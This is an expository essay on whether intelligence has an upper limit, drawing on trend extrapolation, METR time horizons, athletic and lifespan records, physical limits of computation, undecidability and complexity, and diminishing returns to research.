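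Changing from strength to Elo cannot create or remove a ceiling, because the logarithm of a number grows without limit whenever the number does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if one grows without bound exactly when the other does. Adding a constant to a measure, multiplying it by a positive number, squaring it or taking its logarithm gives a similar measure, but converting it into a score with a maximum, such as a percentage, does not.

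Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that gets 90% of its tasks right fails about once in ten tasks. At 99% it fails once in a hundred, and at 99.9% once in a thousand. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average number of tasks between failures grows without limit. A plot of this number could therefore shoot up towards infinity by a particular date, while a plot of the same system's accuracy would reach 100%.

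Ord compares this to an episode in physics. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the hole's edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates and that nothing infinite happens there.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a time between failures. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to make a mistake that makes it fail the task in each hour's worth of human work. If it completes a fraction s of one-hour tasks, its chance of completing a task of t hours is s^t, and its 50% time horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(s) hours.

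| Success on one-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 hours |
| 99% | 69 hours |
| 99.9% | 693 hours |
| 100% | infinite |

Real models are not this regular, since they always fail some short tasks. But the table shows that a hundredfold rise in the horizon can correspond to an increase in the success rate on one-hour tasks from 90% to 99.9%. In Ord's view, an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's collection. A system could achieve that and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing.

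Multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon grew exponentially up to the end of the paper's data in May 2026, but the tasks AI could do didn't get harder by the same amount with each doubling.

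A change of scale can turn a sequence of scores with a ceiling into one without. If successive AI systems have accuracies of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, their accuracy never passes 100%, but their average number of tasks per failure is 2, 4, 8 and so on, which grows without limit. The change of scale keeps the systems in the same order, so it can't affect whether one possible system is the best of all. It can affect whether the scores have an upper bound, so the claim that intelligence has no upper bound is incomplete unless it specifies a scale.

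### When the process behind the trend changes

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. Running shoes show how this assumption can fail. Nike released a new type of racing shoe in 2017, and *Influence of advanced footwear technology on sub-2 hour marathon* (2021) estimated that such shoes had raised the chance of a new men's marathon record in 2021 by 10%. A trend fitted to times from before 2017 would have missed this effect. Even accounting for the shoes, the paper put the chance of an official marathon under two hours above 10% only by 2025. In April 2026, Sabastian Sawe ran 1:59:30 and Yomif Kejelcha ran 1:59:41 in the same London race, according to World Athletics' *Ratified*. This alone does not refute the estimate, since events with a 10% probability sometimes happen.

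A long exponential trend in technology may consist of several short ones. Suppose that each new technique eventually makes a system ten times better and then stops improving it. If a new technique arrives every two years, performance rises tenfold every two years for as long as new techniques keep arriving. Ge and her co-authors prove a mathematical version of this. The product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows roughly exponentially at first, continues to climb at a declining percentage rate until the last midpoint has passed, and then levels off. Whether the trend continues depends on whether somebody finds another technique, which the curve cannot show.

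They applied the idea to AI by treating time horizons as the product of two such curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. METR's November 2026 update found a shorter doubling time than before, so no slowdown had appeared by then, but that was only five months after the reasoning midpoint.

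Changes can also speed up a trend. Ord describes a possible path on which AI capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI systems take over the research and shorten each cycle of improvement. Once the cycles cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally flattens at a ceiling. A curve fitted to any one of these phases would give a wrong forecast for the next.

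### Forecasts of ultimate records in athletics

Sport has over a century of exact measurements on fixed scales, which research on intelligence lacks. In *The Citius End* (2008), Berthelot, Thibault and colleagues analysed 3,263 world records set in 147 Olympic events between 1896 and 2007. They fitted curves to each event that change quickly at first and then approach a limit. On average, records were at 75% of their estimated limits in 1896 and 99% in 2007. The study forecast that half of all records would be within 0.05% of their limits by 2027.

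The fits were close, but there were good reasons for doubt. The average uncertainty in a limit was 2.28% in either direction, more than twice the 1% that supposedly remained. The forecast year of 2027 had a range of 2002 to 2120. To get close fits, Berthelot and colleagues had also divided each event's history wherever progress changed pace and fitted a separate curve to each period, with about 2.5 periods per event. Progress could change pace again, and the limit calculated from the latest period would then be wrong. The forecast also applied only if conditions stayed the same.

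Later records have been mixed. In 2007, Haile Gebrselassie held the men's marathon record with 2:04:26, according to Marathon Handbook's *Fastest Marathon Time*. Sawe's time is 4% lower, an improvement four times as large as the average distance that remained in 2007. Armand Duplantis has raised the pole vault record to 6.31 metres, from 6.16 in 2017. But *Athlete Atypicity on the Edge of Human Achievement*, a follow-up study of the ten best performers each year in athletics and swimming, found that performances had stagnated after a peak in 1988. The men's mile record stood for 27 years before Josh Kerr beat it in July 2026, by only 0.21%. As *Breaking the Mile Barrier* points out, the long wait was not evidence that the old record was a ceiling, because competitors, pacing, money and the number of serious attempts all affect how long a record lasts.

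In *Records in athletics through extreme-value theory*, Einmahl and Magnus (2008) studied how the personal bests of top athletes are spaced, rather than trends over time. They used extreme-value theory, which estimates the probability of rare extremes from less extreme cases. The number of new records that a growing pool of athletes should set is the same for any fixed distribution, but the spacing of the best results depends on the distribution's shape. Roughly speaking, the less the gaps between results widen towards the top, the closer the limit is likely to be.

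Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, estimated the upper limit on speed in the men's 100 metres from thousands of ranked performances. They found that a performance's distance in speed from that limit is roughly proportional to the fifth root of its rank. Because the fifth root of 32 is 2, the fitted line puts 32nd place twice as far from the limit as first place. The gain in speed from 32nd place to first therefore equals the gain that remains between first place and the limit. If the gaps in speed between successive ranks had widened fast enough towards the top, the method would have found no limit.

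Estimates of the fastest possible 100 metres have changed considerably. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (2009) used newer data to revise Einmahl and Magnus's results.

| Study | Men's limit | Women's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus | 9.29 seconds | 10.11 seconds |
| *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* | 9.51 seconds | 10.33 seconds |
| Einmahl and He | 9.56 seconds | 10.34 seconds |

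No sprinter has beaten any of these times. Usain Bolt came closest to a men's limit when he ran 9.58 seconds in 2009. But the latest study, which used data on 5,618 men instead of 970, estimated with 95% confidence that the men's limit is no lower than 9.49 seconds. If that is right, the first estimate greatly overstated how much men could still improve.

The first estimate for the marathon left far too little room for improvement. According to Tilburg University's announcement, men could beat the record by at most 49 seconds. Paul Tergat had set that record of 2:04:55 in 2003 (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, 2026), so the limit was 2:04:06. Gebrselassie ran 2:03:59 in 2008, the year the paper appeared in a journal. The new shoes cannot explain his time, because they came out nine years later. Sawe has since beaten the limit by more than four and a half minutes.

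In a bachelor's thesis, *Ultimate Records in Athletics using Extreme Value Theory*, Gruisen (2017) repeated the calculation with newer data and found that the record, then 2:02:57, could fall by about three minutes, to a limit of about two hours. Sawe has beaten that limit too. Days after his race, an Australian researcher said the record could fall by more than another five minutes, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Lowering the marathon mark*.

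Tilburg University's announcement had also described Jan Železný's javelin record of 98.48 metres and Osleidys Menéndez's of 71.70 metres as apparently unbeatable. Železný's throw was still the men's record in 2017, but the women's record had by then risen to 72.28 metres. In May 2026 Yan Ziyi, a junior, also beat Menéndez's distance with a throw of 71.74 metres.

*Records in athletics through extreme-value theory*, by Einmahl and Magnus, estimates only what was possible "given today's state of the art", so later records due to better training or equipment would not count against its method. But this restriction makes such estimates much less useful for the question of intelligence. A statistical limit for human sprinters doesn't apply to horses or motorcycles. Similarly, a limit estimated from the scores of human chess players or mathematicians would not apply to machines, and one estimated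 from today's AI systems might not apply to the next design.

### Is there a limit to human lifespan?

The same method has produced a dispute about how long people can live. In 2016 Dong, Milholland and Vijg argued in *Nature* that human lifespan has a natural limit. The age of the oldest person to die each year had stopped rising in the 1990s, at about 115. They considered Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122, a rare exception.

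Rootzén and Zholud disagreed in *Human life is unlimited – but short* (2017). They studied people who had lived past 110 and concluded that the risk of death stops rising at that age. Suppose that half of these people die each year. Of 1,000 who reach 110, about 31 will reach 115 and one will reach 120. The chance that any of them reaches 130 is about one in a thousand. If the risk does stop rising, life is unlimited in the sense that no age is impossible, but very few people will live far past 110.

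*The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018), a reply defending the 2016 paper, objects that Rootzén and Zholud assumed what they needed to show by starting with a constant risk of death. The objection has some force. If only 31 people in 1,000 get from 110 to 115, there are very few deaths at later ages, so a test may miss a renewed rise in risk because it has too little data. But the lack of data also weakens the case for a limit near 115, since the age of the oldest person to die each year depends on a handful of people and on luck.

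*Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a statistical review of the dispute, concludes that any limit must be well above the oldest reliably recorded age. Most of its best estimates indicate no limit, and the lower ends of its 95% confidence intervals are at about 130 years. A limit of 115 is therefore very unlikely, but the data can't show whether there is a limit at all, since a limit of 140 and no limit are both possible.

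### What a rising trend can support

Short-range forecasts are the safest use of a trend. Suppose that a logistic curve has reached 5% of its ceiling and that a forecaster mistakes it for an exponential. The forecast will be 5% too high after one doubling time, 15% too high after two, and 75% too high after four. After six, it will be more than four times the true value. So a forecaster can be completely wrong about the ceiling and still make accurate forecasts for a while. For example, Epoch AI's extrapolation of its capabilities index gave a range that just included the next record. Such successes are weak evidence about the distant future, because a forecaster who expected an eventual plateau could have made almost the same prediction.

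The best genuine result so far also sets a minimum for the ceiling. Assuming a particular shape for the curve can raise that minimum. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to progress towards the ceiling, so it is down 10% when the curve reaches 10% of its ceiling. If the rate has fallen by less than that since the beginning, the ceiling is more than ten times the current level. But if growth might slow abruptly, as in Sandberg's example, the ceiling could be only twice the current level with no slowdown yet visible. The logistic calculation doesn't work for METR's time horizons, because their percentage growth rate has risen, which never happens on a single logistic curve.

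Results can refute a proposed ceiling more decisively than they can support one. Gebrselassie's 2008 run was enough to show that 2:04:06 was not the limit for a marathon, just as AI proofs in 2026 showed that the best human mathematicians had not reached the limit for finding proofs. Each such failure is a reason to put less trust in the next ceiling proposed by the same method, but not to think that no ceiling exists. Runners have beaten at least two published limits for the marathon, yet nobody will ever run one in ten minutes. We know this from what muscles, hearts and lungs can do, and could not have established it from past records alone.

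## What limits follow from physics, computation and missing information?

Theory sets some limits on intelligence that no trend can break, although past records don't show whether intelligence has a ceiling. Physics limits how much any piece of matter can compute, mathematics rules out certain all-purpose methods, and reasoning can't replace missing evidence. Some of these limits are very far above humans, while others are already close.

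It helps to separate the levels at which progress could stop. Ord lists six in his paper on intelligence explosions.

| What sets the ceiling | Ord's reason |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose an unbalanced game |
| Available resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars |
| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows |
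| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may use its computing power poorly |
| Training data | Some skills depend on knowledge that nobody has put into words |
| The starting system | Flaws in the first AI may stall its successors early |

Only limits on intelligence itself would constrain every possible mind, because more resources, new designs or new data could raise the others. Ord notes that an intelligence explosion could stop at any of the lower levels, though people sometimes tacitly assume it would end in something like omniscience.

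### Why brains can't simply get bigger

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy at rest, according to Scientific American's 2011 article *The Limits of Intelligence*. Communication accounts for 80% of the energy the cortex uses. A bigger brain needs longer connections, which delay signals. Thicker nerve fibres, or axons, carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Wiring also takes up a larger share of the volume in bigger brains.

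Among most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are further apart. Primates largely avoided this problem. A human brain fits about 100 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain with as many would weigh 45 kilograms.

Shrinking neurons further would make them unreliable. A neuron produces its signals by opening tiny valves called ion channels, and heat can open a channel at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening hardly matters. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that in axons thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

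Laughlin doubts that these demands add up to a hard limit. He expects diminishing returns, with each improvement requiring more resources than the last. The biological evidence therefore doesn't show how much smarter a human brain could be, but it suggests that evolving a much smarter one would have taken a lot of extra resources.

Machines face much looser constraints than brains. A data centre can use millions of times the brain's 20 watts or so, and its signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, while the fastest nerve signals cover little more than 100 metres a second. Noise also affects computer chips. According to a prediction in Scientific American, one stray boron atom would make a difference in a transistor of about 10 nanometres. But engineers can switch to a new design, whereas evolution has to work with parts that are half a billion years old.

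In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) add that a digital system can run faster on better hardware, expand its memory and make exact copies of itself, including everything it has learned. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together.

### How much a kilogram of matter can compute

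In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, later showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Someone who sees a 0 can't tell which of three possible pairs of inputs produced it. Erasing one bit releases at least

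k × T × ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so a device running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

Landauer's minimum applies to erasing information, not to computation as such. Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 how to perform any computation with reversible operations, which lose no information. A real computer would still give off heat because it makes errors and has to erase them.

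Lloyd derived a limit that reversible computing can't avoid. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for any system to change from one distinguishable state to another, and the time is shorter if the system has more energy. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most

2E / (πħ)

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. By Einstein's formula E = mc², one kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules, which gives a maximum of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

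Nobody is likely to build this computer, because to use all its energy it would have to turn its matter into something like a thermonuclear explosion, at more than 500 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits that are a thousand times tighter for parallel computing and a billion times tighter for serial computing. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. If each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of matter stored one bit, and the bits interacted through natural electromagnetic forces, the matter could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

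How far that is above a human depends on how much computing the brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 at under 10%. Sandberg and Bostrom gave higher figures for simulating the brain itself. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three of them: 10^18 for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for a simulation that includes the neurons' detailed electrical behaviour, and 10^25 for one that also includes the brain's metabolism. Simulating individual molecules would take about 10^43, more than the kilogram of ordinary matter could perform, but Carlsmith's estimates suggest that matching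 the brain's abilities takes far less detail.

| Estimate for the brain | Operations a second | Ordinary matter could do | Lloyd's maximum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end of plausible range | 10^13 | 10^27 times as much | 5 × 10^37 times as much |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 10^25 times as much | 5 × 10^35 times as much |
| Carlsmith, probably more than enough | 10^21 | 10^19 times as much | 5 × 10^29 times as much |
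| Sandberg and Bostrom, simulation including metabolism | 10^25 | 10^15 times as much | 5 × 10^25 times as much |

The comparison is rough because the brain estimates count arithmetic operations, each of which takes many of the simple logical operations counted in Lloyd's limits. Correcting for this might shrink each gap by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Even then, a kilogram of ordinary matter could do at least a hundred billion times as much computing as the brain does by any estimate in the table.

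These limits also make Christiano's argument about a fixed budget of operations apply to the real world. He imagined a budget of 10^40 operations, which Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would use up in one second. Any machine of limited size and energy has such a budget for each second it runs, so its abilities have a ceiling. A larger machine could have a higher ceiling, but signals would take longer to cross it, about 100,000 years if it were the size of the galaxy.

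### Why operations are not intelligence

In 2020, when Carlsmith published his estimates, the supercomputer Fugaku could perform about 4 × 10^17 arithmetic operations a second. That was 400 times what he thought was probably enough to match the brain, yet no AI system of the time could do most of what people do. Carlsmith had stressed that suitable software might be very hard to create. Training a system can also take far more computation than running it. One image classifier needed about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but training it took a billion times as many.

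Extra computing may also achieve surprisingly little. Suppose a chess program examines every possible line of play, with 35 legal moves in each position. Looking one ply further ahead takes 35 times as much computing. A program with 10^25 times as much, the gap between Carlsmith's central estimate and ordinary matter, could look only

25 / log10(35) ≈ 16

plies further. Real engines play well because they ignore most lines and judge positions without playing them out. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about AI in general. Brute force fails on almost every realistic problem, and most gains come from searching more efficiently.

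The physical limits leave room for vastly more computing, but we can't infer from them how much better a mind could become by using it. With better algorithms, the extra operations might produce large gains in ability, or most of the operations might be wasted. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing would let today's AI designs succeed at every intellectual task, because their training works poorly where no program can grade the results. For such tasks, algorithms and data could limit ability to far below what physics allows.

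### Questions that no single method can settle

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a checker attempts this and never gives a wrong answer. Someone could then write a second program that feeds its own code to the checker. This program is written to run forever if the checker answers "stops" and to stop if the checker answers "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker can't give one. The second program therefore runs forever, waiting for an answer, and the checker has failed to work that out.

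Anyone who knows that the checker is reliable can follow this reasoning and add the missing answer to the checker. The improved checker handles one more case, but the rival can write a new contrary program against it. Any reliable checker can be improved in this way, so there is no best one.

This limit applies to methods meant to work for all programs, and it doesn't show that any particular program's behavior is impossible to determine. For example, one can write a program that stops only if it finds a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, and the November 2026 proof of the hypothesis established that this program will never stop. Raye overlooks this distinction in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. He cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what programs do, and concludes that one superintelligence could generally predict another only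 by simulating it. But people have proved facts about many individual programs, including one of the checkers that verified the Riemann proof, without simulating them on every input.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes more cautiously that no algorithm can solve every problem, because solving some would require solving Turing's halting problem. If one excludes the impossible problems, calling a system a universal problem solver means little until one specifies which problems remain. A system could fall short of universal problem solving and still outperform every human at every task people care about.

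Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a program could list, some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from those axioms. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as an axiom, but other true statements will still have no proof.

This incompleteness counts both for and against a ceiling. No fixed system of axioms settles every mathematical question, so a mind that never went beyond one system would have a limit. But a mind that adopted new axioms could keep settling more questions without ever running out. It would need good reasons to trust each new axiom, which Gödel's theorem doesn't provide.

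Incompleteness seems to limit humans at least as much as machines, and gives no reason to expect AI to stop at our level. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds can't work like computers, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a formal system can't prove. As Genewein and colleagues note, he proposed that consciousness may involve physics that no computer could simulate, but the more widely accepted view is that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process. Penrose's argument also assumes that mathematicians can tell whether their axioms are consistent, but the logician Gottlob Frege spent years developing axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

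### Problems that take too long

A method can exist and still be too slow to use. The 3-SAT problem is to find values for a set of yes-or-no variables that satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. With 300 variables there are 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations. If Lloyd's ultimate computer could test one combination with each operation, trying them all would take about 10^32 years. A computer 10^25 times as fast could try every combination for only 83 more variables in the same time.

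Cleverness can beat brute force, though nobody knows by how much. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that in the hardest cases of 3-SAT, every additional variable multiplies the time by at least some fixed factor. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

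exp(n / √(log n))

for n variables. The cost of each extra variable thus keeps shrinking, but extremely slowly. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's method is faster than brute force only for problems with more than 10^10000 variables. No computer could even store such a problem. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the result also doesn't establish that P = NP.

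A month later, AI proved a limit of the opposite kind. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, such as ad + bc for the table with rows a, b and c, d. Changing the plus to a minus gives the determinant, which computers can calculate quickly even for large tables. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that the permanent is harder to compute, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Any method that computes it using only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

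Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's minimum as

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

where n is the number of rows and c is some positive constant. The best known method needs about 2^n steps, which is vastly more for large tables. Every intelligence that uses such methods is subject to this minimum, but the true cost could be anywhere between the two figures. The two results together are a warning against treating widely believed limits like proved ones.

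Even a proved limit of this kind usually concerns the hardest cases. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve 3-SAT problems with huge numbers of variables, because real designs contain patterns that a program can exploit. Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions often work well with far less computing than the worst case would require. The team that solved checkers had to examine only about one in every five million positions. Intractability therefore limits a machine's ability to find exact answers in every case, but we can infer little from it about how much better than humans a machine could do at ordinary planning, design or scheduling.

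### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Missing information sets a fairly low ceiling on performance in some tasks, such as weather forecasting. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its present state lead to large differences later. Suppose a forecast's errors double every two days and it becomes useless when they reach 128 times their original size. The forecast then stays useful for 14 days. Measurements twice as accurate would add two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would add about 20. In Raye's terms, the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with precision.

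The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements could never extend weather forecasts beyond about two weeks. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement would add less time than the last. Day-to-day forecasts are now useful for about ten days, so if Lorenz was right, no intelligence could extend them by more than a few days.

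Recent AI work has reopened the question without settling it. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of past forecasts by GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, and the forecasts stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the adjustments relied on knowing the later weather, which no forecaster can know in advance. They also helped a different AI model much less, which suggests that they partly corrected GraphCast's own faults. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig found that another AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a fault that would make the weather look more predictable than it is.

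Other facts can be learned only by experiment. Suppose that people who take a vitamin live longer than people who don't. The vitamin might work, or healthier people might be more likely to take it. Both explanations can fit the same records exactly. More records of the same kind won't distinguish between them, but a trial that assigns the vitamin by coin toss can. Raye concludes that even the highest possible superintelligence, sealed in a room with all of humanity's data, would eventually have to leave and intervene in the world.

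That seems right, but it doesn't show how soon it would have to leave. Existing data may contain many discoveries that people have missed, and a better reasoner could choose experiments that reveal more. But some information is gone for good. If nobody recorded a conversation in ancient Rome and it left no physical trace, no amount of intelligence will recover it.

### Is there only so much to understand?

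Colin McGinn thinks reality limits how intelligent anything can be. In *Limits of Intelligence* he considers the Organians, *Star Trek* aliens who supposedly surpass humans as far as humans surpass amoebas. He finds such a gap implausible because there is only so much to know. He compares reality to checkers, where he thinks nobody will ever be massively better than "you or I", and he doubts that the Organians would be much better than us at logic, arithmetic or chess.

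His examples are evidence against his view. Marion Tinsley lost three games of checkers in four decades, far fewer than most people who know the rules would lose. Magnus Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against a chess engine. People can learn the rules of a game in minutes, but working out what follows from them can take more ability than any human has ever had.

The same is true of logic. Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every set of premises, whether a given conclusion follows. Even logicians who share the same rules can differ enormously in the proofs they find. McGinn writes that there is only so much logic to know and that Mr Spock knows it, but Spock may well apply every rule of inference perfectly and still not know everything that follows from them.

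McGinn also considers an argument inspired by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A person can learn everything about a bat's brain and still be unable to work out what it is like to be a bat, however well they reason. McGinn accepts that giving the person a bat's experiences would solve the problem. If so, the obstacle is missing information, as with the vitamin, and it would affect people equally regardless of their intelligence.

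McGinn's main argument is harder to dismiss. If reality contains a finite number of facts, nobody can know more than all of them. Gödel's result shows that mathematics has no such limit, but McGinn could reply that the physical world does, or that most of the remaining mathematics isn't worth knowing. But two minds could know the same facts and differ in how quickly they use them. A finite reality also wouldn't mean that humans have come nine tenths of the way. McGinn bases that guess on how much people have discovered, and gives no independent way to measure how much is left.

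## Do gains in intelligence keep producing gains in results?

A person or machine can become much more intelligent and achieve only slightly more, because results also depend on materials, money, data and time. For example, if Lorenz was right about how predictable the atmosphere is, even a flawless reasoner could add only a few days to weather forecasts. A field's results can therefore level off while the people and machines working in it keep improving, so a plateau in results is weak evidence of a plateau in ability. The debate about returns to intelligence is over how often and how soon results level off in this way.

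### More researchers for the same progress

For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress stayed steady only because companies kept hiring. If the pace is proportional to the number of researchers, a team that could double chip density in two years in 1971 would have needed about 36 years by 2014, even though its members were as able as before.

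*Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, gives two more examples. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that AI systems doing research would also find the remaining discoveries harder to make, although he accepts that they would cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge that research requires.

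François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a small model of scientific discovery in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He imagined a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of effort required, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another, and each could put 100 points of effort into the set of remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that science advances roughly linearly because growing resources offset growing difficulty.

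Chollet then considered an AI that does research on AI. Each discovery makes the AI faster but adds less knowledge than the one before. If each adds half as much as the last, the total can never reach twice the first contribution, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and progress slows towards zero. This result depends on his assumption that the supply of discoveries is finite. He acknowledged that with an infinite supply, progress would be proportional to effort, and that a large enough finite supply could allow exponential progress at first. His claim that real science advances linearly is also hard to test, because nobody has a unit for measuring how much physics advanced between 1940 and 1990.

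The figures for chips, drugs and crops show what additional researchers achieved, not what more intelligent ones would have achieved, since human brains hardly changed over those decades. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that standard economic models of research imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. If Tadepalli is right, the returns to hiring more people could fall steeply while the returns to greater ability stayed high.

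There is little direct evidence of high returns to ability, however. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Thorstad quotes, argues that a relatively small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one example, from a time when the easiest discoveries in computing had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines.

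### Waiting for experiments

Kelly (2017) uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading all the literature and thinking about it. Biologists need to run experiments, and they can't speed up a cell's metabolism, so the experiments take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles.

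Simulations can replace some experiments, but Kelly argues that they run faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and researchers have to test in real time whether the omission matters. A simulation of every molecule in a human body, for example, would run more slowly than the body. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but not to solve problems such as cancer instantly.

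Mukunda adds that people use intelligence first where feedback is fastest and clearest. OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, and a computer can check a proof, but it may take years to learn whether a cancer treatment works. Once AI has transformed mathematics, programming and other fields with quick feedback, the remaining problems will be those where intelligence helps less. If so, the average return to intelligence will fall even if AI systems keep improving, and the early successes will have led people to expect the later ones too soon.

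This seems a good reason not to extrapolate from mathematics to medicine. But the speed of feedback in a field can change, as one of Mukunda's own examples shows. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac River. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which gave them quick, cheap answers to questions they could otherwise have settled only by flying. A more intelligent researcher may be better at inventing such shortcuts, so a field with slow feedback today might not stay that way.

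Mukunda's other main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. About 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The example shows that brilliant physicists needed the plants to build the bomb. But the 4% figure doesn't measure how much their brilliance contributed to the result, because inexpensive work can be indispensable, and designing the plants also took a lot of intelligence.

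Engineers have a formula for the effect of a part that can't be accelerated, known as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work can't go any faster, and everything else goes k times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times as fast. If a tenth of the work can't be accelerated, the job can never go more than ten times as fast, however large k becomes.

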